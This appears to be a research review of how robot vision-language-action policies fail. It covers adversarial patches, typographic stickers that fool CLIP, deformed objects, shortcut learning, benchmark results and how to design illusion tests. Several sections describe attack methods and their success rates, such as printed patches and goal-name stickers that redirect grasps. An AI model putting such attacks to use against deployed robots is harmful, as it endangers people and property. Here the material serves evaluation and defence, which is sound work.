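In the 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, a UR10e arm with one fixed webcam attempted three kinds of task over 100 trials in total. The patch had an attack success rate of just over 43%, compared with up to 100% in simulation. The arm might have failed some of these trials without the patch, since OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time in simulation with no patch.

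Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a printed adversarial pattern can make a robot fail at its task. They mounted an 18 cm square patch on a rigid stand, roughly facing an overhead camera, while OpenVLA controlled a real arm. With the patch in place, the robot's success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 36 of 50 trials to 6 of 50, and its success at moving a toy tiger between two bowls fell from 29 of 50 to 4 of 50.

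These drops are far too large to be chance. The experiment did not test an ordinary printed sheet of the same size, so some of the effect may come from the presence of a large, unfamiliar object. But random patches did little harm in simulation, so this probably explains only a small part of a 50- or 60-point drop.

The newer attack's stronger results may partly reflect favourable conditions. The patch was an 18 cm square, almost as wide as a sheet of office paper, and the stand kept it facing the camera. A patch's share of the image falls with the square of its distance from the camera, so moving the camera about 30% farther away reduces a patch from 5% of the image to 3%. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulated comparisons, OpenVLA-oft succeeded 61.5% of the time with a patch covering 5% of the image and 79.8% of the time with one covering 3%.

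Lighting is the largest gap in the evidence. Lu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues (2024) used only geometric random changes during optimization, so their patches were not optimized to work under a yellow lamp or in shadow. The 2026 experiment used a real camera and a real print, but it didn't compare different lighting.

Tae and Lee's simulations hint at how poor light might affect a printed patch. When they let each pixel change from its starting value by at most 5% of the full brightness range, the patch caused at most 8.2% of tasks to fail. With a limit of 10%, it caused 97% to fail. A faint pattern can therefore be enough, but there seems to be a threshold. If prints behave the same way, dim light that reduces contrast could disable a patch completely instead of just weakening it.

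Tae and Lee tested their patch only in simulation, but its position on the gripper would suit a real sticker. The gripper moves with the wrist camera, so the distance and angle between them hardly change. For π0, the sticker would need to be only 2 to 3 cm wide. Lighting and focus would still vary, and the attacker would need to touch the robot to attach the sticker.

Lu and colleagues also report results labelled "physical", but most come from patches made with real images and tested in the simulator. Their evidence from a real arm is a small set of filmed trials on three tasks, all of which failed with the patch. They suggest that the "physical" patches did less damage because real images are more varied and because a real arm's smoothing and mechanics absorb some errors. Only the first explanation can apply to the simulator scores, since no real arm was involved.

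### Patterns that keep grippers away from hands

The same kind of optimization can make a robot safer. Many grasp-quality networks score every point in an image without recognizing what is there, so they sometimes give a high score to a human hand or to an object right next to one.

In *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) optimized a pair of patterns, one for the colour image and one for the depth map. A separate network finds the person's hand in each frame, and software pastes the patterns over it before the grasping network receives the image, so the person doesn't have to wear them.

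The patterns make the hand look like an excellent place to grasp. The optimization rewards a high score inside the pattern and a large margin over the scores around it, so the scores of nearby objects fall. The software then sets the hand's score to zero, which leaves objects farther away as the best choices.

The team tested this with a real arm in five scenes. A person twice moved a hand to within half a centimetre of the robot's target and took it away. The robot had to turn away each time, return when the hand left, and finally grasp the object. It succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts with the basic patterns and 23 of 25 with patterns that the software adjusted to the shape of the hand, a difference that could easily be chance.

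The system was not compared with a simpler method, such as setting all scores to zero within a few centimetres of the hand. That method would be easy to add, because the system already needs to know where the hand is. Failures in 2 or 4 of 25 attempts would also be too many for a robot with no other protection. Because the pattern is digital, the results don't show whether a printed glove would have the same effect.

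### How printed words compete with appearance

A typographic attack uses readable text to make a vision-language model take an object for what the text says. The best-known target is CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and each produces a list of numbers, or vector. Training makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. The similarity score is:

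similarity = (image vector · text vector) ÷ (length of image vector × length of text vector)

To identify an object, software compares a picture of it with phrases such as "a photo of a cup" and picks the phrase with the highest score. Images on the web often contain writing that matches their captions, so written words also help match images to captions during training. A visible word can therefore raise the score for the thing it names, even when the object looks nothing like it.

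*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) reviews how common this weakness is. In the SCAM benchmark, which tested 99 vision-language models on objects with misleading handwritten notes, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average, with drops for individual models ranging from about 3 to 66 points. CHAI optimized the wording, colour and position of signs and misled real robotic vehicles in more than 87% of trials. This method combines a typographic attack with the kind of search used to make adversarial patches.

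### Stickers in a simulated home

Iranmanesh and Liu's own experiment tested whether a sticker could make a household robot fetch the wrong thing. They used HomeRobot, a simulated robot that has to find a named object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. Their version works as follows:

1. An object detector called DETIC outlines each object in view, and the depth camera gives its position.
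2. CLIP compares a cropped picture of each object with the name of the goal. If the best score is above 0.28, the software labels that object as the goal.
3. The software stores the label in a 3D map made of 5 cm cells.
4. A fixed program sends the robot to the labelled position, makes it pick up what is there, and sends it on to the destination.

CLIP scored the correct object between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25, so a printed word can change the label by adding only a few hundredths to another object's score. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a sticker with the goal's name scores about as high as the goal itself.

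Without stickers, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 episodes and failed only at the final placement in another 49. Iranmanesh and Liu tested the stickers on these 59 episodes so that they could attribute a wrong pick to the sticker. In each episode, they put a sticker with the goal's name on a surface along the robot's expected path, closer to the starting point than the real object.

The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 episodes (68%). In 7 of these it delivered the wrong item, and in the other 33 it carried the item to the destination but failed to place it, as it had with the real object before. The robot never rechecked the false label once it was in the map. Sometimes it passed a sticker, explored for several seconds and then came back for it. In the 19 episodes where the attack failed, the sticker's score never reached the threshold, usually because something hid the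 sticker or the robot saw it from a bad angle.

In 37 of the 40 wrong picks, the robot picked up the sticker itself, which was possible because the simulator doesn't model contact and simply attaches an object to the gripper when the two are close enough. A real two-finger gripper could hardly lift a sticker from a table, so most of these picks would probably become empty grasps. In the other three, the sticker was visible behind a knife, which raised CLIP's score for the cropped picture, and the robot picked up the knife. These three cases are more worrying because a real robot could make the same mistake.

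The other main limitation is that Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP, the vulnerable part, themselves. The original HomeRobot uses only DETIC, which they say is not susceptible to printed words. They defend the change by noting that other robots use CLIP to identify objects, and they also misled one of these, a navigation system called EmbCLIP. Even so, the 68% applies to their modified robot, not to household robots in general. A control with blank stickers or unrelated words would have helped show that the text was responsible, though the scores already suggest it.

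It isn't clear how this applies to VLAs. OpenVLA's vision system includes SigLIP, which links images and text in much the same way as CLIP, and SCAM found that models of this kind are vulnerable too. But a VLA has no separate step that labels objects. A misleading word might change where the arm goes, or the policy might still follow the object's shape and position.

### Objects that are hard to hold

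Some attacks change the object's shape so that a grasp fails even when the cameras and the policy work correctly. In 2019, a Berkeley group that included Jeffrey Mahler, who had led *Dex-Net 2.0*, designed objects that are difficult to grasp from any direction. Wang, Han and colleagues, from the group behind the partially observable attack, point out in *AdvGrasp* (2025) that this goal often leads to strange and conspicuous shapes. Their method instead deforms an ordinary object slightly to make one particular grasp fail.

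The physics begins with friction. A finger that presses on a surface can resist a sideways pull only up to a limit:

sideways force ≤ friction coefficient × pressing force

AdvGrasp's simulations use a friction coefficient of 0.6. A 1 kg object weighs about 9.8 N, so two fingers that grip it in line with its centre of mass must each press with at least 9.8 ÷ (2 × 0.6) ≈ 8.2 N. If the fingers are off to one side, gravity also twists the object, and they must press harder. AdvGrasp changes the object's shape to increase this twist. It also tilts the surfaces under the fingers, which leaves less margin against bumps and shaking.

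In simulations of 20 objects, altering the shape raised the average force a two-finger gripper needed to lift a 1 kg version from 19.8 N to 26.1 N, although 6 of the objects needed less force. The team also 3D-printed two of the objects and weighted them with lead. A real gripper lifted both originals and dropped both altered versions at the same force. The grasp stayed the same in all these tests, but a policy that saw the new shape might have chosen a better one.

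The appearance of these objects matches their shape, so they are not illusions, but a network can still misjudge them. PointNetGPD, which rates grasps from the shape around the fingers, did not reliably recognize bad grasps on the altered objects. A network can also rate a good grasp too low. Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a 2024 attack by Alharthi and Brandão that lowered a network's grasp ratings by changing one pixel or adding a barely visible ball to the scene. The object was as easy to hold as before, so the grasp could still have succeeded despite its low rating.

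## Why policies act on appearance

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in its demonstrations. For each recorded frame, the training program compares the policy's action with the demonstrator's and adjusts the network to shrink the average difference:

loss = average over frames of (policy's action − demonstrated action)²

Some policies use another measure of difference, but the loss still depends only on the action, not on which part of the image produced it. If everything that looks like a ball in the demonstrations is a ball, a policy that responds to colour gets the same loss as one that responds to shape. Colour is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right action in the training data but is not what makes the action right.

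### Two small datasets

Suppose a robot should reach for a solid ball and otherwise stay still. The demonstrations contain 100 frames of an orange ball and 100 frames of an empty desk. Two numbers describe each frame. Colour is 1 if an orange disc is in view and 0 if not. The solidity signal is 0.2 for a ball and 0 for a flat surface. It is weak because, as with the paper ball, the evidence of height may amount to a few pixels. A very simple policy adds the two numbers with weights a and b:

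output = a × colour + b × solidity signal

The correct output is 1 (reach) for the ball and 0 (stay) for the empty desk. Every pair of weights with a + 0.2b = 1 gives zero loss.

| Policy | a | b | Ball | Empty desk | Orange print |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Solidity only | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Result of ordinary training | 0.96 | 0.19 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |

The three policies behave differently only on the print, which is not in the data. Ordinary training starts with both weights at zero and makes many small changes that reduce the loss. The colour signal is five times as strong as the other, so its weight grows five times as fast. By the time the loss reaches zero, colour accounts for 96% of the output.

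We can now add ten frames of a printed orange ball, in which the demonstrator keeps the arm still. Fitting the print requires a = 0, and fitting the ball then requires b = 5, so only the solidity policy still has zero loss. The policy from the first dataset now has an average loss of 0.044, and further training will change it.

The prints need some variety, though. If all ten have a white border, a larger network could learn another shortcut, which is to reach for anything orange without a white border.

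### Correlations in real robot data

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) give a general version of this argument in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They separate the factors that matter to the task, such as the instruction and the object's position, from those that don't, such as the camera's viewpoint. A policy has learned a shortcut if its actions depend on an irrelevant factor. Policies can learn shortcuts whenever relevant and irrelevant factors are correlated in the training data.

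They measure the link on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). For a dataset made of two equal parts that have no tasks or viewpoints in common, it is:

link = 4 ÷ (diversity + 4)

Diversity here is the entropy of the tasks plus the entropy of the viewpoints, in bits, summed over both parts. When each part has one task and one viewpoint, diversity is 0 and the link is 1; when each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, diversity rises to 8 bits and the link falls to one third.

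Large robot datasets tend to have strong links between how a scene looks and which task is performed in it, because they combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own cameras and objects. In one simulated test, three policies trained on such a collection were told to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

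Xing and colleagues tested the effect of weakening the link between viewpoint and task on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0 on one object filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B, then swapped the viewpoints. The policy succeeded 20% of the time and often ignored the instruction, carrying out the task it had learned from that viewpoint. After the team added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and the policy stopped carrying out the wrong task. Some of the gain may come from having more demonstrations, but the training data still showed each of the original two objects from only one viewpoint.

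More variety in the training data doesn't help if it brings new correlations. In one simulation experiment, the number of viewpoints rose from 2 to 10, but each task had its own viewpoint. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, fell to zero on new combinations of task and viewpoint.

### Grasping at nothing in LIBERO-PRO

In the standard LIBERO benchmark, each test task repeats a training task with slightly different starting positions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm still went to the usual spot and closed its gripper. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" hardly changed the motion either. The paper shows these cases in pictures without trial counts, so it is unclear how often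 they occur.

The benchmark has 50 episodes per task. This table shows the average results, as percentages, for 40 tasks that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) list on the *LIBERO PRO Webpage*.

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 92 | 97 |
| Colour, texture or size of objects | 96 | 90 | 96 |
| Wording of the instruction | 98 | 92 | 96 |
| Background | 68 | 41 | 52 |
| Positions of objects | 0 | under 1 | 21 |
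| The task itself | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The position result matters most for illusions. Zhou and colleagues report that when a bottle was moved, the gripper went to its old location. A policy that reaches for whatever looks like a bottle should have followed it, since the bottle's appearance hadn't changed. π0.5 did better than the other two policies, but its results were nearly all-or-nothing, with success in at least 88% of episodes on 7 tasks and in none on 25.

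These policies would therefore probably close the gripper on a photograph in the usual spot, but they might do the same over a bare table. This seems to be a different weakness from reaching for a picture wherever it appears.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also warns that LIBERO scores above 95% may hide weaknesses. The main objection to both benchmarks, raised in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), is that the changed scenes lie outside LIBERO's training data, so a drop in scores might only show that the policies generalize poorly.

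### High scores without reading

Jiang and colleagues' own tests avoid this problem. They first checked whether a high score requires the abilities it is assumed to measure. They trained a probe with about 0.09 billion parameters, consisting of an image encoder and a small network that outputs actions, with no language encoder and no large-scale robot pretraining. Instead of the instruction, the probe received a code for the task number, which identified the task but carried none of the instruction's meaning.

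| LIBERO task set | Probe | OpenVLA (7 billion parameters) | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 53.7% | 98.8% |

The probe did far worse on benchmarks with more variation. It scored 60.4% on the standard version of RoboTwin 2.0, where the best result is 95.8%, and 18.8% on RoboCasa, where the best is 79.2%. Its LIBERO scores are slightly inflated because the team tuned it for each task set and reported the best of several checkpoints. Even so, a high LIBERO score is not enough to show that a policy understands instructions or can handle unfamiliar scenes. Jiang and colleagues add that a capable policy would also score highly.

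Their next tests changed only things that already varied in training. In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, policies train with blocks in many poses but are always tested with the same few. When the team drew new test poses from the training range, X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 to 3.14 completed tasks out of five. The averages for two older policies fell by 0.75 and 0.50 tasks.

A block-stacking task in SimplerEnv (simulated versions of real robot set-ups) comes closer to a depth illusion. Jiang and colleagues placed the target block on top of another block. The two policies with the highest original scores coped with a reversed instruction but did much worse with the raised block. The paper suggests that the single fixed camera hides height, which may force policies to treat every block as if it stood on the table. This failure resembles that of PointVLA's competitors, which tried to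 grasp bread at its old height, except that raised blocks were about as common in the training data as the official test conditions.

### Scenes that allow only one task

A policy can ignore the instruction if the scene alone is enough to identify the task. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure this with scene entropy, the uncertainty about the task that remains once the starting scene is known. If every task has equally many demonstrations, it is:

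scene entropy = sum over scenes of (share of tasks in the scene × log₂ of the number of tasks in the scene)

LIBERO's scene entropy is 0.880 bits, about the same as a choice between two equally likely tasks. RoboFollow, which has 75 tasks in six groups of scenes, has a scene entropy of 3.782 bits, about the same as a choice among 14 equally likely tasks.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine policies on 3,750 demonstrations and tested them at four levels. L0 repeats the training conditions, L1 swaps the objects' positions, L2 combines familiar words in new ways, and L3 changes both layout and wording. The intent score measures whether the policy goes for the correct target at each stage, even if the grasp then fails. This table averages the score over the four kinds of scene. Motus is a world action model.

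| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.1 | 56.0 | 38.5 | 36.1 |
| π0.5 with no instruction | 14.9 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 12.0 |
| π0 | 93.6 | 43.5 | 26.7 | 29.8 |
| Motus | 67.7 | 29.7 | 24.1 | 25.8 |

Training on ambiguous scenes made π0.5 depend on language, since it could do almost nothing without an instruction, but it didn't learn the general meaning of the words. In scenes about spatial relations, π0's intent score fell from 98.2% to 0 when the objects swapped places. Five other policies also scored 0, though one of them had barely learned the original tasks. Random choices among the objects would sometimes have been right, so a score of 0 suggests that these policies had linked each instruction to a place on the table.

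The same could happen with depth. Training on demonstrations that include photographs would penalize a policy for ignoring flatness, but the policy might learn a narrow rule that works only for those photographs.

In a small test on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with instructions used in its training and 6 of 40 with new ones. The two sets had different mixes of picking and stacking, so the new tasks may also have been harder.

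### Colour and camera angle

In *RoboView-Bias*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) changed the appearance of a simulated grasping task while keeping the task the same. Their 2,127 test cases cover 141 object colours, 21 camera poses, 9 small camera rotations and 9 camera distances. They tested π0 and two systems in which a general vision-language model directs the robot. One of those two systems, MOKA, uses separate networks to locate objects.

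The bias coefficient for colour, for example, is the standard deviation of the success rate across colours divided by the average success rate. It is never zero in practice, because each case had only five runs. If every colour had the same true success rate p and the runs were independent, chance alone would give a coefficient of roughly √((1 − p) ÷ 5p). The table includes this chance value, with all values in percent.

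| What changed | π0: success | π0: coefficient | π0: chance alone | MOKA: success | MOKA: coefficient | MOKA: chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 53.9 | 37.6 | 41 | 22.9 | 139.3 | 82 |
| Small camera rotation | 57.8 | 36.8 | 38 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 39 |
| Camera distance | 44.2 | 52.9 | 50 | 68.9 | 35.2 | 30 |
| Camera pose | 30.2 | 84.9 | 68 | 38.1 | 91.7 | 57 |

For π0, only camera pose produced clearly more variation than chance would. The colour coefficient is therefore weak evidence of a colour bias in π0, although the paper treats it as a bias. MOKA's larger values are more convincing, but part of the excess could come from some object shapes or positions being harder than others.

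Average success by colour group is better evidence. All three systems generally did better with strong colours such as red than with grey or white. The paper attributes this to the underlying vision-language models. For π0, the training data may be a simpler explanation. Its demonstrations varied the object's shape and position but apparently not its colour, and the default colour seems to have been red.

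Every system also failed completely from some camera poses, even though the team had checked that the object was clearly visible. Moving the camera changes where an object appears in the image but not where the gripper must go, so a policy that links image positions directly to motions will miss.

### Information that does not reach the motion

A policy can contain information that has no effect on what the robot does. Xu (2026) found this for weight in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*. Xu trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven VLAs. A classifier using the activations for the object's name could pick the heavier of two new objects about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

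Xu then made containers heavier in simulation and signalled the change through the instruction or visible contents. A milk carton, for example, went from 32 to 309 grams. For three of the six VLAs in this test, the commands just after the grasp changed no more than they did between repeated runs. The other three lifted differently, but not in a way that fits the weight. SmolVLA lifted more slowly even when the new wording called the container empty, and π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted visibly full containers faster.

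According to Xu, the likely cause is that demonstrations mainly record whether a task succeeds, so a policy may succeed by lifting everything the same way. LIBERO also sets an object's weight by its volume, so these policies never trained with two cartons of the same size but different weights. A policy could likewise succeed without using depth if the training objects always stand at the same height.

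RoboFollow makes a similar comparison for vision. Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, answered 19 of 20 questions about the objects in one kind of scene. A policy built on it scored 67.9% on intent in the training layouts, but 6.3% after the objects swapped places. Fine-tuning may have damaged the model's understanding, but training the model on questions and actions together didn't solve the problem.

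The best evidence on depth comes from the swapped-depth test by Rasool and colleagues, in which policies trained with incomplete depth maps hardly used them. Holes covering only 0.9% to 6.1% of the image, depending on the encoder, were enough to halve the drop in success caused by swapping the depth map. In an extra task, pushing an object across a table, the policies showed no measurable use of depth and gained nothing from it, possibly because colour images are enough when the object stays on the table.

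### Four explanations of a grasp at a picture

A policy might reach for a photograph of a ball for at least four reasons. It may be unable to represent depth, or it may represent depth without using it. It may be replaying a memorized motion. Or the photograph may be outside its training data, in which case the grasp is weak evidence about how the policy treats pictures in particular. The table lists the behavior expected under each explanation when the experimenter changes the scene.

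| Explanation | Picture moved | Picture removed | Picture beside a real ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot represent depth | The gripper follows it | No reach | No preference for the real ball |
| Represents depth but does not use it | The gripper follows it | No reach | No preference for the real ball |
| Replays a memorized motion | The gripper goes to the old place | The gripper reaches anyway | The gripper goes to the usual place, whatever is there |
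| Outside the training data | No definite prediction | No definite prediction | No definite prediction |

The first two explanations predict the same behaviour, so telling them apart requires looking inside the network. A classifier like Xu's could test whether the policy's activations distinguish a ball from a print. Nobody seems to have done this with a policy shown a photograph, so we don't know, for example, whether Diffusion Policy's encoders preserved the evidence that the paper ball was flat.

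The predictions about moving and removing a picture are also untested. The nearest results come from LIBERO-PRO, which moved and removed real objects rather than pictures. They suggest that the policies it tested were repeating memorized motions.

*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) proposes a form of memorization in which a diffusion policy finds the training image most similar to the current one and recalls the actions that went with it. Even when given pictures of cats and dogs, Diffusion Policy produced an action sequence from its training data. If the proposal is right, appearance selects which stored motion the robot carries out. Such a policy would seem to follow a moved picture if the demonstrations covered many positions. Placing the picture between two demonstrated positions would reveal recall if the gripper went to one of those positions instead of to the picture.

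The cats and dogs also complicate the fourth explanation. If any strange image can trigger a stored motion, the orderly grasps in the picture tests are weaker evidence that the policies responded to the picture as they would to the object. But the raised-block and CALVIN results show that fixed habits can make policies fail even when nothing in the scene is new to them.

The mirrored tabletop test comes closest to showing a policy a picture beside the real object, and VPP2 made empty grasps in nearly every episode of it. The real objects were visible and started in the same positions as without the mirror, so repeating its usual motions would have taken the gripper to the right place. The changed image must have altered the motion, either by drawing the gripper towards the reflections or by triggering the wrong stored sequence.

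## How illusion tests are designed and read

Either the reflections or the unfamiliar look of the mirrored tabletop may have caused VPP2's empty grasps, because the test had no control for unfamiliarity. Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they began testing whether visual illusions affect how people grasp. Much of what they learned about test design applies to robots.

### Grasping experiments with people

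When a person reaches for an object, the thumb and index finger open wider than the object and then close on it. The widest opening, called the maximum grip aperture, comes before the fingers touch anything and increases steadily with the object's size. Researchers can therefore use it to measure the size that the movement allows for, without asking the person any questions.

Two displays are common in this research. In the Ebbinghaus display, a disc inside a ring of large circles looks smaller than an identical disc inside a ring of small circles. In the Ponzo display, two lines converge like railway tracks, and an object near the narrow end looks longer than an identical one near the wide end. For grasping experiments, researchers replace the drawn target with a real disc or bar.

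*Size-Contrast Illusions Deceive the Eye but Not the Hand* (Aglioti, Desouza and Goodale, 1995) reports the best-known experiment. Aglioti and colleagues put two Ebbinghaus displays side by side, each with a thin disc like a poker chip in the middle. Some pairs of discs were the same size but looked different, and others looked the same but differed in size. The illusion strongly affected the 14 participants' judgements, but their grip aperture depended mostly on the disc's true size. Aglioti and colleagues concluded that the brain guides skilled movements with visual processes separate from those behind conscious perception.

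The illusion changed judgements by 2.5 mm and grip aperture by 1.6 mm. According to *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions*, researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that grasping is immune to the illusion, even though the effect on grip was about 65% of the effect on judgement.

Franz, Gegenfurtner and colleagues argued in *Grasping Visual Illusions* (2000) that even the remaining difference came from a mismatch between the tasks. Participants had judged size by comparing two discs, so both displays added to the error, but they had grasped only one disc at a time. Franz and colleagues showed 26 people a single display in both tasks. In one task, participants adjusted a circle on a monitor until it looked as big as the disc. In the other, they picked up the disc while wearing glasses that turned opaque as soon as the hand moved. The illusion had the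 same effect on both tasks.

In a further experiment, the illusion was larger when two displays were compared directly than when the effects of each display were measured separately and added together. The difference is usually about 50%. Correcting for this by dividing the 2.5 mm illusion measured in 1995 by 1.5 gives about 1.7 mm, very close to the 1.6 mm effect on grip.

Franz and colleagues also pointed out that two measures can respond differently to a real change in size, so their raw effects aren't comparable. The correction is simple:

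corrected effect = measured effect ÷ slope

The slope is how much the measure changes when the object really grows by 1 mm. *The functional subdivision of the visual brain* (Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues, 2016) gives typical values. The slope can be 1.6 when people show an object's size with their thumb and finger, and it is about 0.82 for grip aperture. An illusion equivalent to a real change of 1.5 mm would then appear as 2.4 mm in the size estimate and about 1.2 mm in grip aperture. Anyone comparing the raw numbers would wrongly conclude that the illusion affected grasping only half as much as perception.

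Supporters of the 1995 conclusion proposed instead that the grip changes because people treat the printed circles as obstacles. The small circles usually lie so close to the disc that the fingers have to go around the whole ring, while the large circles leave a gap about as wide as a finger. The grip could therefore change without any illusion of size.

Kopiske and colleagues tested whether the Ebbinghaus illusion affects grip or the surrounding circles act as obstacles. They tested 144 people in four laboratories, after a journal had reviewed and accepted their plan. They combined small and large circles with narrow gaps (3 to 5 mm) and wide gaps (11 to 13 mm). A narrow gap should widen the grip regardless of circle size if the circles act as obstacles, while small circles should widen it regardless of the gap if the illusion is responsible. The two explanations therefore differ on whether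 the grip should be wider for small circles with a wide gap or large circles with a narrow one. The grip was wider with the small circles, as the illusion predicts. With the usual Ebbinghaus displays, the corrected effects on grip and judgement were almost equal.

Researchers still disagree about how much size illusions affect grasping. *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion* (Whitwell, Garach and colleagues, 2023) describes the effect on the grip as minimal, and other illusions give different results. Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues (2020) used an illusion that changed judgements by about 10% but had no effect on grasping (*Why some size illusions affect grip aperture*). They suggest that the Ebbinghaus display is unusual because it also changes where the edges of the disc seem to be, and that people grasp by moving their fingers to positions on the object.

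The strongest evidence for a separation between action and perception is a case where grasping and size judgements go in opposite directions. In *A double dissociation between action and perception in bimanual grasping* (2020), people used both hands to grasp objects when the shorter one looked longer. Their hands opened to 253 mm for the shorter object and 260 mm for the longer one. When they only indicated the sizes, they showed 215 mm for the shorter object and 205 mm for the longer one. Whether an illusion affects grasping seems to depend on the illusion, so a result with one display is weak evidence about another.

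### Comparing what a model reports with what a robot does

The human experiments suggest measuring reports and actions separately, with tasks as similar as possible. Asking a vision-language model which of two mugs is nearer, then having a policy built on that model reach for one mug, would repeat the 1995 mismatch between a judgment about two objects and an action on one. A better test would ask the model for the position of one mug and compare its answer with where the gripper closes, using the same images for both.

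The slope correction also applies here. Suppose moving a real mug by 10 cm shifts the gripper's closing point by 9 cm and the model's stated position by 6 cm, so the slopes are 0.9 and 0.6. If an illusion shifts the closing point by 3.6 cm and the stated position by 2.4 cm, dividing each error by its slope gives the same result, equivalent to moving the mug 4 cm. The illusion therefore affects the policy and the model equally, although the policy's raw error is 50% larger.

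Grip aperture is a less useful measure for robots. Some policies output a gripper opening, but if the gripper opens fully before every grasp, the opening does not vary with the object's size. The position where the fingers close is usually a better measure.

The opaque glasses stopped people from correcting their movement halfway. A similar test for robots is to record where the first chunk of actions leads. That chunk depends only on the first images, so the recording separates the initial mistake from any later correction.

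Comparisons between people and policies also need to control for practice. A Ponzo display can stop affecting people's grasps within a few trials while still affecting their size estimates. A policy with fixed weights and no record of earlier trials can't improve this way, but an agentic policy that keeps notes might, so the experimenter should clear them between trials.

### Illusion tests for vision-language models

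A model can answer a question about an illusion correctly without processing the image properly. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tests for this with near copies of ten well-known illusions, called illusion-illusions, in which the illusion has been removed. In the copy of the Ebbinghaus display, one of the central circles really is bigger. Nine of the ten sets also include a plain control, such as a single triangle for a question about how many triangles there are.

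The three leading models in the test, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, treated most of the illusion-illusions as real illusions, answering, for instance, that two clearly unequal circles were the same size. When told at the start of the question that the image was a visual illusion, they did this for all or nearly all of the illusion-illusions. They also described some of the plain controls as illusions. Their correct answers about the real illusions therefore probably came from recognizing a famous kind of picture.

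These models are old, and each illusion had only one image of each type, so the scores no longer matter much, but the design is still useful. For a robot that should ignore printed pictures, the equivalent of an illusion-illusion is a real ball on a sheet of white paper. A policy that has learned to avoid anything with a paper border would leave the ball on the desk, yet it would pass a test that used only prints.

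*Beyond What Meets the Eye* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents MSIBench, which comes closer to manipulation. It has 904 photographs of everyday scenes that look like something they are not. One shows a mug full of milk that seems upside down because the surface of the milk resembles the bottom of the mug. If asked to put a straw in the mug, a model that makes this mistake may plan to turn it over first, which would spill the milk. Every photograph comes with true-or-false and open-ended questions, and 107 tasks require a plan of two to six steps. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for five of the 20 models tested.

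| Model | True or false | Open-ended | Action plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7 | 85.5 | 63.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.3 | 69.6 | 39.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 64.4 | 52.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3 | 50.5 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8 | 42.9 | 46.7 |

Models that answered questions better did not always write better plans. Grok 4.1 Fast scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the true-or-false questions, where guessing would score 50%, but it wrote fewer than half as many correct plans.

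Models may do worse at planning than at answering questions for reasons other than the illusions. A plan is harder to get right than a single answer, since one bad step can ruin it, and the planning tasks use only some of the photographs. There are also no ordinary photographs with the same goals for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the gap the illusions cause, or whether models understand illusions better than they act on them.

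Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the questions, which people then checked, and also graded the open-ended answers and the plans. This might favour another Gemini model. When the prompt instructed the models to inspect the visual evidence first, the planning scores of three closed models rose by 10 to 13 percentage points, so a fair test needs the same prompt in every condition. Stronger models than those tested are now available, and no robot carried out the plans.

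### Building a robot test

To test whether a policy that picks up mugs will also reach for a photograph of one, we should change one cue at a time. A photograph lying flat on the table keeps the mug's colour, outline and shading but removes its height. If the photograph leans against a box, the box adds real height, so we cannot tell whether the policy responded to the image or the height.

To build the display, the experimenter photographs the real mug from the robot's main camera and prints the picture, stretched to allow for the camera's angle, so that it covers the same part of the camera's image as the mug did. The experimenter then saves images of the mug and the print from every camera, at the start and at several points along the approach. If the wrist camera shows an obviously distorted mug from the start, a policy that ignores the print has passed a fairly easy test. If the robot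 has a depth sensor, the experimenter should also save its depth maps to check later whether the sensor measured the print as flat.

It also helps to show the main camera's images to a few people or to an object detector. If they can easily tell the print from the mug, the print may be a poor copy, and a policy's refusal to grasp it means little.

The test then needs several conditions:

| On the table | What it checks |
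|---|---|
| Real mug | Whether the policy can do the task at all |
| Photograph of the mug | Whether the policy reaches for the picture |
| The same photograph cut into squares and shuffled | Whether any colourful sheet attracts the gripper |
| Nothing | Whether the arm repeats its trained motion anyway |
| Real mug on a white sheet | Whether the policy avoids whatever looks like a print |
| Real mug beside its photograph | Which of the two the policy chooses |

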